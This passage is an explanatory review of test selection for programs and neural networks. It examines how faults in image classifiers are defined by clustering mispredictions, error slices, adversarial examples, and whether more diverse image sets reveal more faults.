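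They also tested six web applications, giving each method eight hours per application and measuring how many of the possible steps between pages the tests covered. Edit distance covered more than random testing over the same number of early tests. But choosing its tests took so long that it ran only 1,162 on average, against 3,877 for random testing, and it ended with slightly less coverage. Pair counts ran about as many tests as random testing and covered more, except on the two simplest applications. These results don't show which method finds more faults.

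### When selecting for diversity pays

Measured times from these studies agree with the break-even rule. The triangle figures are estimates that assume 66,000 tests for both methods:

| Program and method | Time to choose a test | Time to run a test | Result against random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle mutant, all distances | 43 ms | 0.00016 ms | About 280,000 times slower |
| Web applications, edit distance | 16.7 s | 5.0 s | 82.1% coverage against 83.4% |
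| Web applications, pair counts | 0.5 s | 4.0 s | 86.4% coverage against 83.4% |
| First grep mutant, category tallies | 0.0064 ms | 0.30 ms | 13 ms to find the fault against 31 ms |

The time to run a test should include the time to check its result. While a person spends a minute checking an output, a computer can calculate hundreds of millions of simple distances, so the time spent choosing tests hardly matters. Even a slow measure can save time overall. Selecting from 1,000 inputs with test set diameter took up to an hour, but if each check takes three minutes, avoiding 20 checks makes up for that hour. With the 45% saving that Feldt and colleagues measured on their find-and-replace program, a tester who otherwise needed about 45 random tests would avoid about 20 checks.

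However, people who check results by hand can check only a few, and spacing the tests gains little until their number approaches 1/θ, as in the example of the single failing interval. With 20 tests, ideal spacing raises the chance of finding such an interval from 64% to 100% at a failure rate of 0.05, but only from 18% to 20% at 0.01. At 0.001, the chance is about 2% either way.

So selecting for diversity is worthwhile only if a test takes longer to run and check than to choose, and if there are enough tests, given the failure rate, for random ones to overlap. Slow programs with automatic checks can meet both conditions, provided the method doesn't compare every pair of tests. So can a suite in which many tests fail, like the one for the safety monitor that Hemmati and colleagues tested, and a neural network that gets one image in eight wrong, where most of the effort goes into labelling.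 For a function that runs in a microsecond, running more random tests works better. For a mature program whose output someone must check by hand, clues about where faults are likely, such as which code changed recently, are more useful than the distance between tests.

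## What counts as a fault in a neural network?

A developer can trace a program's wrong answer step by step to the statement that caused it, such as the line without the century rule in the leap-year function. A neural network has no such line, because its answers come from many adjustable numbers, called weights, acting together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution*, tested a version of the digit-reading network LeNet-5 with 89,698 weights, a large share of which contribute to every answer. If it reads a 7 as a 1, small changes to many different weights could correct that answer, and each would alter other answers too. Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, says this implicit decision logic makes a fault hard to define. Repairing the network doesn't reveal the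 fault either, because engineers usually retrain it with more labelled inputs, which changes many weights at once.

Researchers therefore look for causes in the inputs. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a root cause by what the failing images have in common. Its example is a network that monitors car seats and makes mistakes when a child seat has a bag in it. Engineers can train the network on more images of child seats with objects in them or, if that doesn't work, add a radar sensor. A fault in this sense is a kind of input that the network handles badly. Like a fault in code, it gives engineers something to fix, but it doesn't explain why the network makes the mistake. The training images may have contained too few bags, or the network may be too small to tell a bag from a child.

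### Why not count wrong answers?

One fault can cause many failures, as in the leap-year function, so the tester who finds the most mispredictions has not necessarily found the most faults. Counting mispredictions would be simpler, though, and require no theory of what causes them.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues make this argument, but they had already tried simply counting mispredictions. In preliminary experiments, they found no significant correlation between a test set's share of mispredictions and either its diversity or its neuron coverage (the share of the network's neurons that it activates). They suspected that repeated mispredictions had obscured the relationship. There may have been no relationship, since spreading tests apart reduces repeats without changing the expected number of failures. Because they adopted a count of causes only after finding no significant correlation with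 the simpler measure, the new measure needs independent evidence to support it.

### Grouping mispredictions into clusters

Their method of counting causes works as follows:

1. Train the network, run it on the training and test images, and collect all the mispredictions.
2. Pass each mispredicted image through VGG-16 and keep its 512 features. Add two more numbers for the image's true label and the label the network gave it.
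3. Shorten these lists of 514 numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours.
4. Group the shortened lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense areas.
5. Discard the images that belong to no group.
6. Count each remaining group, or cluster, as one fault.

Step 3 is needed because points in 514 dimensions are so thinly spread that dense areas are hard to find. HDBSCAN extends a simpler algorithm, DBSCAN, which draws a circle of fixed radius around every point. A point with enough neighbours inside its circle is a core point. DBSCAN joins core points that lie in one another's circles into a cluster, along with the other points in those circles, and treats everything else as noise. HDBSCAN does this for many radii and keeps the clusters that last longest as the radius shrinks. It can therefore find both tight and loose clusters, and the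 user does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

The user does have to choose other settings, such as the smallest group that counts as a cluster and how tightly UMAP may pack the points. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations for each network and image collection, and chose among them mainly by two scores. One is the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, the point scores

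(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the clustering's score is the average over all points. A point four times as far from the next cluster as from its own scores 0.75. The other score, DBCV, compares the density inside clusters with the density between them. Both run from −1 to 1. The chosen clusterings had silhouette scores of 0.64 to 0.75 and DBCV scores of 0.53 to 0.74, and gave these counts:

| Images | Network | Mispredicted test images | Discarded as noise | Clusters |
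|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet-5 | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | LeNet-4 | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| Cifar-10 (objects and animals) | 12-layer network | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| Cifar-10 | ResNet20 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | LeNet-5 | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

The noise makes up 3% to 9% of the mispredicted test images. The researchers consider this small, but it is large compared with the number of clusters. If every discarded image had its own cause, the first count would rise from 85 to 143 and the last from 147 to 360. The researchers acknowledge that they undercount faults, and accept this because they think faults that cause many mispredictions matter more. That is reasonable for a tester who wants to raise a network's accuracy, but less so for one looking for rare and dangerous failures.

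Under this method, a test set detects a fault if it contains at least one image from the fault's cluster. *TEASMA* (2023), which studies how to judge whether a test set is adequate, and *DeepGD* (2023), which proposes a selection method, both count faults this way. One image is enough to show that something is wrong, but probably not enough to identify the cause. In an earlier user study by Attaoui and colleagues, analysts could identify the cause after looking at five random images from a cluster.

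In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) applied the method, with its original software and settings, to three larger networks. They counted 319 faults on Cifar-10, 690 on Cifar-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 5,801 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their Cifar-10 network, ResNet18, has far more clusters than the two in the table. We can't tell from the count alone whether it has more faults or the algorithm divided its mispredictions more finely. Cluster counts are therefore safest for comparing test sets on one network with one clustering.

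### Is a cluster one fault?

Repairing a fault in a program removes all the failures it causes and leaves failures caused by other faults unchanged. Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for a similar effect in neural networks. For each cluster, they added a random 85% of its images to the original training set, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. They did this five times per cluster. If a cluster is one fault, retraining should improve accuracy on the held-out images much more than on the other clusters.

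They did this for the ten largest clusters of each of the two Cifar-10 networks, because many clusters were too small to split and retraining takes a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on four kinds of data, with three randomly chosen clusters for each:

| Data | Clusters tested | Accuracy on the rest of the cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar-10, 12-layer network | 10 largest | 67% | 28% |
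| Cifar-10, ResNet20 | 10 largest | 69% | 30% |
| MNIST digits | 3 random | 67% | 21% |
| Road images, to predict steering angle | 3 random | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps, to detect malware | 3 random | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews, to classify as positive or negative | 3 random | 79% | 16% |

The gap between the last two columns is wide everywhere, and in all 32 cases the cluster used for retraining improved more than the others. This is good evidence that the clusters reflect something about the network under test, and not just about the network that supplied the features. The 2026 repetition also shows that the result isn't limited to photographs.

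Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the other clusters improved because repairing one fault partly repairs related ones. But the original network misclassified every image in these clusters, so accuracy started at zero and could only go up. A network retrained on nearly the same data will usually get a slightly different set of borderline images wrong, which probably explains some of the 16% to 32% improvement.

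The test shows that images in a cluster belong together, but it gives little evidence that the number of clusters is right, so it can't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that each cluster represents a unique fault. If a cluster mixes two faults, a random 85% of it will contain images of both, so retraining will repair both, and the held-out images will improve just as if there had been one fault. If the algorithm has split one fault into two clusters, retraining on one should also repair the other, but the researchers report only the average over all the other clusters. For the 12-layer network there are 186 of these, so if one rose from 28% to 67%, the average would go up by only 0.2 percentage points. On the Cifar-10 networks, the test also covers only the largest clusters, about one in twenty.

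The number of clusters also depends on the tools. Zhang and colleagues compared several tools for each step on the film reviews and the Android apps. For the reviews, features from the language model RoBERTa gave a silhouette score of 0.91, while features from BERT, a similar model, gave 0.16. Replacing UMAP with principal component analysis, an older way to reduce dimensions, lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.25 on the reviews and from 0.83 to 0.06 on the apps. Zhang and colleagues kept the combination with the best scores, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues had. A high score means the clusters are compact and well separated, but UMAP's clusters can be compact partly because of how tightly the user lets it pack the points. The retraining test is stronger evidence because it involves the network itself.

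### Planting the causes

Another check is to create failures with known causes and see whether the clusters match those causes. Attaoui and colleagues did this with six networks for cars that did tasks such as estimating a driver's head position or predicting a steering angle. They took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them until it failed. The nine alterations included drawing a mask over the driver's mouth, blurring the image, darkening it, and placing an unfamiliar object such as a washing machine on the back seat. Because the network had been right before, the researchers could attribute each failure to the alteration.

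They then ran 99 combinations of feature extraction, dimension reduction and clustering on the failing images, and scored the clusters in two ways. Purity is the share of a cluster's images that have its most common cause. Coverage is the share of causes that account for most of the images in at least one cluster. The best combinations averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage, and still did well when a cause accounted for less than 10% of the failing images. The top combination used features from a pre-trained network, UMAP and DBSCAN, which is close to the method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

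These results make it unlikely that good clusters mix many causes, a possibility the retraining test could not rule out. But neither score drops when the algorithm splits one cause into several clusters. If it divided each of nine causes into five pure clusters, purity and coverage would both be 100%, and a researcher who counted clusters would report 45 faults instead of nine.

The planted causes are also easier to find than natural ones, because a mask or heavy blur changes every affected image in the same visible way. Attaoui and colleagues explain that they planted causes because natural ones cannot be identified objectively, since readers might disagree about whether an image is too dark. For images from a simulator, the researchers could at least make informed guesses, such as that a network will struggle when the angle of a driver's gaze is near the boundary between two categories.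 With ordinary photographs, someone has to look at the images to find the cause. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) presents an earlier method of this kind, in which software groups the images into clusters and engineers infer the causes from what the images in each cluster share.

### Other definitions of a network fault

The simplest alternative to clustering is to define a fault as a pair of true and predicted labels, which *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* takes from Gao and colleagues. Anyone with the labels can count these pairs and get the same answer, without choosing a feature extractor or any settings.

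But label pairs don't match causes well. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a network that classifies a driver's gaze into eight directions, with no class for the middle centre. When the driver looked there, the network sometimes output "top centre" and sometimes "top left", so one cause produced two label pairs. It also output "top centre" for some eyes whose true angle was close to the boundary between two directions, so the same wrong label had two causes.

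Ten classes also allow at most 90 pairs. The 12-layer Cifar-10 network has 187 clusters, so some must share their most common pair, and counting pairs would merge them. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 999,000 pairs, and a small test set will seldom produce the same pair twice, so the number of pairs will be close to the number of mispredictions. The definition doesn't apply to a network that predicts a steering angle.

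A third approach borrows mutation testing from ordinary software. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* describes two levels of mutation that Ma and colleagues proposed. At the source level, a researcher changes the training data or the training program, for instance by mislabeling some images, and trains a new network. At the model level, the researcher changes the finished network directly, for example by adding random noise to some of its weights or swapping two neurons. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* uses model-level mutants because they need no retraining and so take much less time to make. It drops one operation, which shuffles weights, because the resulting mutants behaved almost exactly like the original network.

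With mutation, the researcher knows exactly what changed. In ordinary software, the original program serves as the correct version, so a test that gives a different result on the mutant has exposed a defect. A network that gets 12% of its images wrong is a poor reference, because a mutant that answers differently may be correcting a mistake. Model-level mutants therefore mainly show which inputs the network is unsure about, and *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* uses them to predict which inputs the network will get wrong. Source-level mutants come closer to the usual meaning of a fault. If the researcher removes all rear views of trucks from the training data and the new network then fails on them, the cause is known. But that cause was planted, and knowing it doesn't help count the faults the original network already had.

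### Do clusters favour diverse test sets by construction?

Geometric diversity and the fault clusters use the same 512 VGG-16 features. A test set scores high on diversity when its feature vectors point in different directions, and it finds many faults when its mispredictions fall in different clusters of those vectors. A diverse set might therefore cover more clusters regardless of how the network under test behaves.

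As an extreme example, suppose 10,000 images form ten equal groups of lookalikes, and the network gets a random 12% of each group wrong, for reasons unrelated to what the images show. The mispredictions will form ten clusters, one for each group. If each cluster counts as a fault, a test set of 100 images from one group will find one fault. A set with ten images from each group has a 72% chance of including a misprediction from any given group (1 − 0.88¹⁰), so it will find 7.2 faults on average. The diverse set looks about seven times better, although the groups' mispredictions don't have separate causes.

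Aghababaeyan and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a control on two of their six networks. They applied the same clustering to all the test images, whether the network had classified them correctly or not. They then drew 60 random test sets at each of four sizes, and counted how many of these data clusters and how many fault clusters each set touched. If the fault clusters merely copied the groups in the data, the two counts should rise together. The Spearman correlations were:

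| Images per set | Cifar-10, 12-layer network | MNIST, LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.27 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 300 | −0.04 | −0.002 |
| 400 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

None is positive and significant. The −0.27 is significant (p = 0.04), but with eight tests there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will reach that level by luck. The researchers conclude that no confounding factor affects their main result, a correlation of 0.25 to 0.37 between diversity and faults on these two networks.

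Each of these eight results is weak evidence on its own. With 60 test sets, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.3, which is as large as the correlation the result is meant to defend. Together the results are more convincing, because they average −0.03, which would be very unlikely if the true correlation were 0.25 at every size. So for these two networks, the number of fault clusters a random set touches does not simply follow the number of data clusters it touches.

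However, the control can detect copying only if random sets differ in how many data clusters they include. In the extreme example, a random set of 100 images will almost always include all ten groups, so the count of data clusters would be ten for nearly every set and could not correlate with anything. The control would not reveal this problem, even though all the faults in the example are spurious. How much the real control rules out therefore depends on the number of data clusters, which the researchers do not list with the correlations.

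It also leaves open whether separate clusters have separate causes. Suppose a network misreads any photograph with a watermark. VGG-16 learned to recognise objects, so its features may largely ignore the watermark, and the algorithm would put watermarked trucks in one cluster and watermarked deer in another. A varied test set would include more of these clusters and be counted as finding several faults when there is only one. The retraining test offers some protection, since retraining on the trucks should also fix the errors on the deer. The low average accuracy on other clusters suggests that no single cause accounts for most of them, but that average would not reveal a few clusters with a shared cause.

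Aghababaeyan and colleagues warn that inaccurate clusters could make the correlation between diversity and faults look weaker than it is. Random errors do this, but errors that follow the VGG-16 features make the correlation look stronger, and they favour diversity over scores that don't use those features, such as neuron coverage or uncertainty. The same concern applies to *DeepGD*, which selects inputs partly by geometric diversity and counts faults with VGG-16 clusters. It is smaller for the method of Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, which selects inputs by other information, including the network's own outputs, and uses VGG-16 only to count faults.

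Counting faults without these features could avoid the overlap. Zhang and colleagues cluster images with features from another network, ResNet-50, but both networks are usually trained on ImageNet and probably produce similar features for the same pairs of images. Label pairs are cruder but don't depend on image features. The 2020 heatmap method is more promising because it groups failing images by how much each neuron in the network under test contributed to the wrong answer. If diverse sets also found more faults by that count, shared features would be unlikely to explain the result.

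## Do a neural network's failures lie close together?

The case for spreading tests apart relies on three assumptions. First, nearby inputs mostly pass or fail together. Second, failure regions are large compared with the gaps between tests, so random tests would often hit the same region twice. Third, the tester's measure of distance puts inputs that fail for the same reason near each other. Many numerical programs satisfy all three because simple conditions in the code divide their inputs into connected patches. A neural network has no such conditions, so we need separate evidence for each assumption, and whether they hold may depend on whether we compare images by their pixels or by their feature vectors.

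### Errors on recognisable groups

Neural networks make many of their mistakes on particular kinds of input. Researchers call a group of inputs an error slice if the inputs have something in common and a network does worse on them than usual. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face-recognition systems were significantly less accurate on women with darker skin. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) cites a similar result for networks that classify skin lesions, which do worse on darker skin because too few of their training images show it.

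Language models have error slices too. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that often misses toxic comments about one demographic group. On several slices, they could predict which errors belonged to the slice after a person had checked only 2% to 10% of the available examples. This suggests that the errors in a slice resemble one another.

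Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for slices without anyone naming the groups in advance. Their method works as follows:

1. Pass every input through a pre-trained network to get its feature vector.
2. Link each input to its nearest neighbours.
3. Give each input i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that maximise Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ. Here lᵢ is the loss, which is high when the network under test is badly wrong about input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets how much the links count, and the weights may not add up to more than a fixed share of the data.
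4. Take the inputs with the largest weights as the slice.

The method therefore favours wrong answers that are also neighbours. The researchers then looked at samples from each slice to see what the inputs had in common:

| Task and category | What the sampled inputs shared | Accuracy on the slice | Accuracy on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, blond people | Men | 33.8% | 76.4% |
| Hair colour, other people | Women in vintage styles | 75.7% | 98.2% |
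| Chest X-rays, healthy patients | Taken from the left side | 63.3% | 91.0% |
| Online comments, toxic | Mostly positive about minority groups | 25.2% | 61.2% |

In driving scenes, the pedestrian and traffic-light slices consisted of pictures taken at night. For the comments, the researchers asked ChatGPT to describe how the slice differed from the rest of the category, then checked its answer.

The low accuracies are weak evidence on their own, because the method searches for wrong answers. The shared traits are more convincing. When the researchers instead chose the blond people with the highest loss, regardless of similarity, they could hardly find a common pattern. So some of the network's errors lie close together, but its worst errors are not all of one kind.

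The researchers also tried a benchmark of 886 test cases in which the failing group is known beforehand. Of the ten images their method ranked most likely to belong to the group, 47% to 61% did, depending on the type of group. For three earlier methods, the figure was 18% to 53%. Neighbouring feature vectors therefore help find a failing group, but many of the images identified this way don't belong to it.

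### Groups that only partly fail

Every input in a program's failure region fails. But the network got a third of the blond men right, so even this slice is only a region where failures are more common.

This makes each test less informative. Suppose a tester thinks a group of images is equally likely to be bad, with 33.8% accuracy, or ordinary, with 76.4%. One correct answer lowers the chance that the group is bad from 50% to 31%, and three correct answers lower it to 8%. In a program where all the inputs in a group behave alike, one pass would show that the whole group is handled correctly. A tester who spreads tests so widely that each group gets only one will therefore overlook some bad groups.

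In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can tell from a slice where a network fails. They used a network that detects objects such as giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs. Fifteen computing students looked at groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of picture they thought the network did badly on. Two slice-finding algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had chosen 40 of the groups, and another 20 were random samples of the network's errors. The researchers gathered photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

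About half of the descriptions were correct: 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' slices. The three students who saw each slice all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

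A group of errors can therefore look consistent even when the network handles most similar pictures well. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out the correct answers. The fault clusters of Aghababaeyan and colleagues could mislead in the same way, because they contain only mispredicted images. A tight cluster of misread 7s, for example, does not show how many similar 7s the network read correctly.

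*VISLIX* (2025), a tool for examining object detectors, looks for dense groups among a detector's errors. It then adds the correct detections that are about as close to a group as its members are to one another, and calculates the detector's precision and recall on the enlarged group. Researchers could do the same with fault clusters to find out what share of each neighbourhood fails.

### Adversarial examples

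An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. The change is often too small for a person to see, so a photograph that the network classifies correctly can have a near-identical copy that it misclassifies.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, used this fact to argue against methods that divide a network's inputs into small cells according to how its neurons respond. They found adversarial examples throughout the cells, while natural inputs were very sparse. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019), the same group explains that these methods, like partition testing, depend on the inputs in each part passing or failing together. If nearly every cell contains some failing inputs, one passing input does not show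 that the others in its cell will pass.

However, failing inputs can be close to almost every image and still be extremely rare. For example, a single artificial neuron might add up the 784 pixels of a small digit image, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and we may change each by 0.01. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every other pixel shifts the total by 7.84. If we choose the directions at random, the shift is typically about 0.28 (0.01 × √784), 28 times smaller. The chance that random directions match the attacker's is 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴. Kim and colleagues also distinguish random noise from changes designed to mislead the network.

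Adversarial examples therefore show that not all of an image's neighbours share its outcome, but nearly all of them still could. A tester who picks from a pool of ordinary photographs will hardly ever find an adversarial example. Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider such inputs mostly unrealistic and say they test a network's robustness rather than its accuracy. Kim and colleagues add that testing with adversarial examples alone can miss failures on ordinary but tricky inputs. Adversarial examples are a stronger objection when an attacker chooses the inputs, or when a tester creates new ones by altering images step by step.

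For natural inputs, another result in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency* gives some support to the idea that similar inputs share outcomes. Li, Cao and colleagues estimated a network's accuracy by labelling only a few images, chosen so that the activity they produced in the network's last hidden layer, just before its output, was distributed like that of the whole collection. This method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision.

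The explanation is a standard identity. Let H be 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let Z be the image's last-layer activity. Then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z]).

The first term on the right is the variation among images with the same activity, and the second is the variation between images with different activity. Ideal sampling on Z removes the second term. If the method came close to this ideal, halving the number of labels means that Z accounts for about half of the variation in whether the network is right. If images with similar activity were no more likely than chance to share an outcome, the method would not reduce the number of labels needed. Z is the activity of the network under test, so the result may not hold for features from a separate network such as VGG-16.

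### Pixels and features

Images that fail for the same reason can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical line of 20 white pixels on a black background. Moving it one column to the right turns 20 pixels off and 20 on, so the straight-line distance between the two images is √40, or 6.3. Adding a bar of six pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7, at a distance of only √6, or 2.4. The 1 is therefore closer to a 7 than to a shifted copy of itself. Pixel distance is informative at very short range, because a network usually gives the same answer for two images that differ by a little random noise, but few pairs of natural images are that close.

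Feature vectors do better, though mostly for near neighbours. Yu and colleagues compared two scores on 202,599 photographs of faces. One was the variance of a group's feature vectors, and the other counted the nearest-neighbour links within the group. A score that tracks meaning should indicate a tighter group whenever the group becomes more specific. The link score did this every time, rising for example from 0.35 for blond people to 0.38 for blond women. Variance did not always do so. It rose from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men, which indicates a looser group.

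The researchers conclude that straight-line measures miss some of the meaning that the links capture. However, blond men may vary more than blond women, and a subgroup can be more spread out than the group it belongs to. Even so, the results suggest that feature vectors show which images are alike more reliably than they show how different two unlike images are.

Geometric diversity uses the directions of all 512 features. The fault clusters come from a different geometry, because UMAP mainly preserves neighbours and the clustering also uses each image's true and predicted labels. Two similar pictures of a 4, one misread as a 9 and the other as a 1, may therefore fall in different clusters although they count as nearly the same test in the diversity score.

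Researchers who look for error slices have met the same problem. *AIA²* (2026) groups inputs by their content and the network's predictions, because grouping by content alone ignores the network's behaviour and grouping by predictions alone mixes unrelated inputs. Another limitation, according to *GH-ESD* (2025), is that a region of feature space often does not match any concept a person would recognise, so a tester may know that the network does badly there without knowing what new images to collect.

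### What happens in 512 dimensions

In a program with two numeric inputs, a tester can cover the input space fairly evenly with a few hundred tests. This becomes impossible as the number of inputs, or dimensions, grows. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the input space is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. A smaller cube with half the side length fills a quarter of the square, an eighth of the cube, and 2⁻⁵¹² of the space in 512 dimensions:

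| Dimensions | Share filled by a cube of half the side | Side of a cube that fills 0.1% | Average distance between two random points | Typical variation in that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.001 | 0.33 | 71% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.27 | 19% |
| 512 | about 10⁻¹⁵² % | 0.99 | 9.23 | 3% |

Splitting the range of each of 512 features in half and putting one test in every resulting cube would take about 10¹⁵⁴ tests. A cube-shaped failure region that gives a failure rate of 0.001 must span almost the whole range of every feature, so it is not a small patch that a tester can avoid testing twice.

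Distances also become nearly equal: in 512 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs are between 8.8 and 9.7 apart. If every candidate is about equally far from the earlier tests, adaptive random testing chooses almost at random. Points can get much further apart only by moving towards the corners, where every feature is at its minimum or maximum. Two random corners are about 16 apart. A method that maximises distance will therefore tend to select extreme inputs.

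Research on adaptive random testing offers little evidence about spaces this large. Huang and colleagues found 73 studies that simulated numeric inputs, and 96% of them included two-dimensional inputs. At most four studies tested any given number of dimensions above four, and none went beyond 15. Huang and colleagues report that the method does better when inputs have few dimensions, the failure rate is low, and the failures lie in a few compact regions.

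Chen and colleagues' 2019 review reports that some versions become less effective as dimensions are added, partly because they tend to choose tests near the edges of the input space. Several researchers have tried to correct this. One method divides the space into parts and keeps the average position of the tests in each part near that part's centre. In simulations it did much better than other versions in higher dimensions. Another method starts with a spread-out set and repeatedly moves the tests to increase the smallest distance between them, but it gained very little and required knowing the shape of the failure region in advance.

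Running time can also grow with the number of dimensions. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) analyses a variant that divides the input space into cells to avoid comparing each candidate with every earlier test. Its running time grows in proportion to 3ᵈ for d dimensions, a factor of 9 for two dimensions, 59,049 for ten and about 10²⁴⁴ for 512.

### Real images fill very little of the space

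The calculations above assume that inputs can be anywhere in the space, but real images occupy only a small part of it. If we set every pixel at random, we get static and almost never a legible digit. Yu and colleagues state the common view that high-dimensional data usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface with far fewer directions of movement than the space around it. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but the digit varies in only a few ways, such as slant, size and thickness.

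This reply removes the worst of the problem. Distances between real images vary much more than distances between random points, because two pictures of trucks have more in common than a picture of a truck and a picture of a deer. A tester who picks from a pool of real images also cannot choose a point in an empty corner of the space, though a method that maximises distance may still favour the oddest images in the pool.

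But a low-dimensional surface can still be too large to cover. Suppose digits vary in only ten independent ways, and we split the range of each into a low half and a high half. There are 1,024 combinations, so 100 test images would leave at least 90% of them untested. Spreading tests over real images works better if the images form a limited number of groups, because the tester then only needs to test images from each group. The error slices suggest that such groups exist, but some of them may be very small.

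### How large are the failure regions?

The counts that Aghababaeyan and colleagues give for their six networks allow a rough estimate of each region's size. Excluding images that belong to no cluster, the average cluster size ranges across the networks from 7 to 19 test images, or 0.07% to 0.14% of the test set. The networks get about one image in eight wrong, but the failure rate of a single fault, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues count faults, is only about one in a thousand.

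In a small random test set, few mispredictions share a cluster. For the network ResNet20, 1,306 mispredictions among 10,000 test images fall into 177 clusters. A random set of 100 images will contain 13.1 of these mispredictions on average. If the clusters were equally large, those mispredictions would come from 12.6 different clusters on average. Counting each cluster as one fault, avoiding every repeat would therefore reveal only half a fault more. With 400 images, the averages are 52.2 mispredictions and 45.3 clusters, so avoiding every repeat would increase the number of faults found by up to 15%.

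Real clusters differ in size, which makes repeated failures from the same cluster more common. If half of the mispredictions were in a tenth of the clusters, a random set of 100 inputs would find 11.9 faults, compared with 12.6 if the clusters were equally large. If the clustering algorithm had split 35 equally large causes into 177 clusters, the random set would find 10.9 of the causes, and avoiding repeats could increase that number by up to 20%.

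These figures are counts of failing images that share a cause, so they do not depend on whether the tester measures distance in pixels or in features. With a budget of 100 images, the failure regions are too small in either space for spacing alone to help much. A diverse set could find many more faults than a random one only if it also contained more mispredictions, and spacing the images apart does not guarantee that.

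## Do more diverse image sets reveal more faults in a neural network?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that random image sets with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults in all 30 of their comparisons. They found this even though avoiding repeated faults would add very few new ones to a random set of 100 test images, where few mispredictions share a fault cluster. Their experiment is the main evidence for a correlation between diversity and fault detection in neural networks.

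### The experiment

The researchers used the six networks and four image collections for which they had already counted fault clusters. For each network they followed the same procedure:

1. Draw 60 random sets of 100 images from the test images.
2. Score each set for geometric diversity and for standard deviation, using features from VGG-16.
3. Count the fault clusters that each set reveals.
4. Calculate Spearman's ρ between the 60 diversity scores and the 60 fault counts.
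5. Do the same with sets of 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images.

All the sets in a comparison are the same size, so size cannot explain a correlation. For geometric diversity, the correlations were:

| Images | Network | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
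| Cifar-10 | 12-layer network | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Cifar-10 | ResNet20 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The correlations average 0.31, and the researchers count all 30 as statistically significant, with p-values from 0.002 to 0.05. (One printed version of the results labels the SVHN figures as Fashion-MNIST, but they match the number of significant correlations listed for SVHN.) A set of 1,000 images would score zero on 512 features, so the last column must use features from a different layer of VGG-16. Its correlations are about as high as those in the other columns, which suggests that the result does not depend on one layer.

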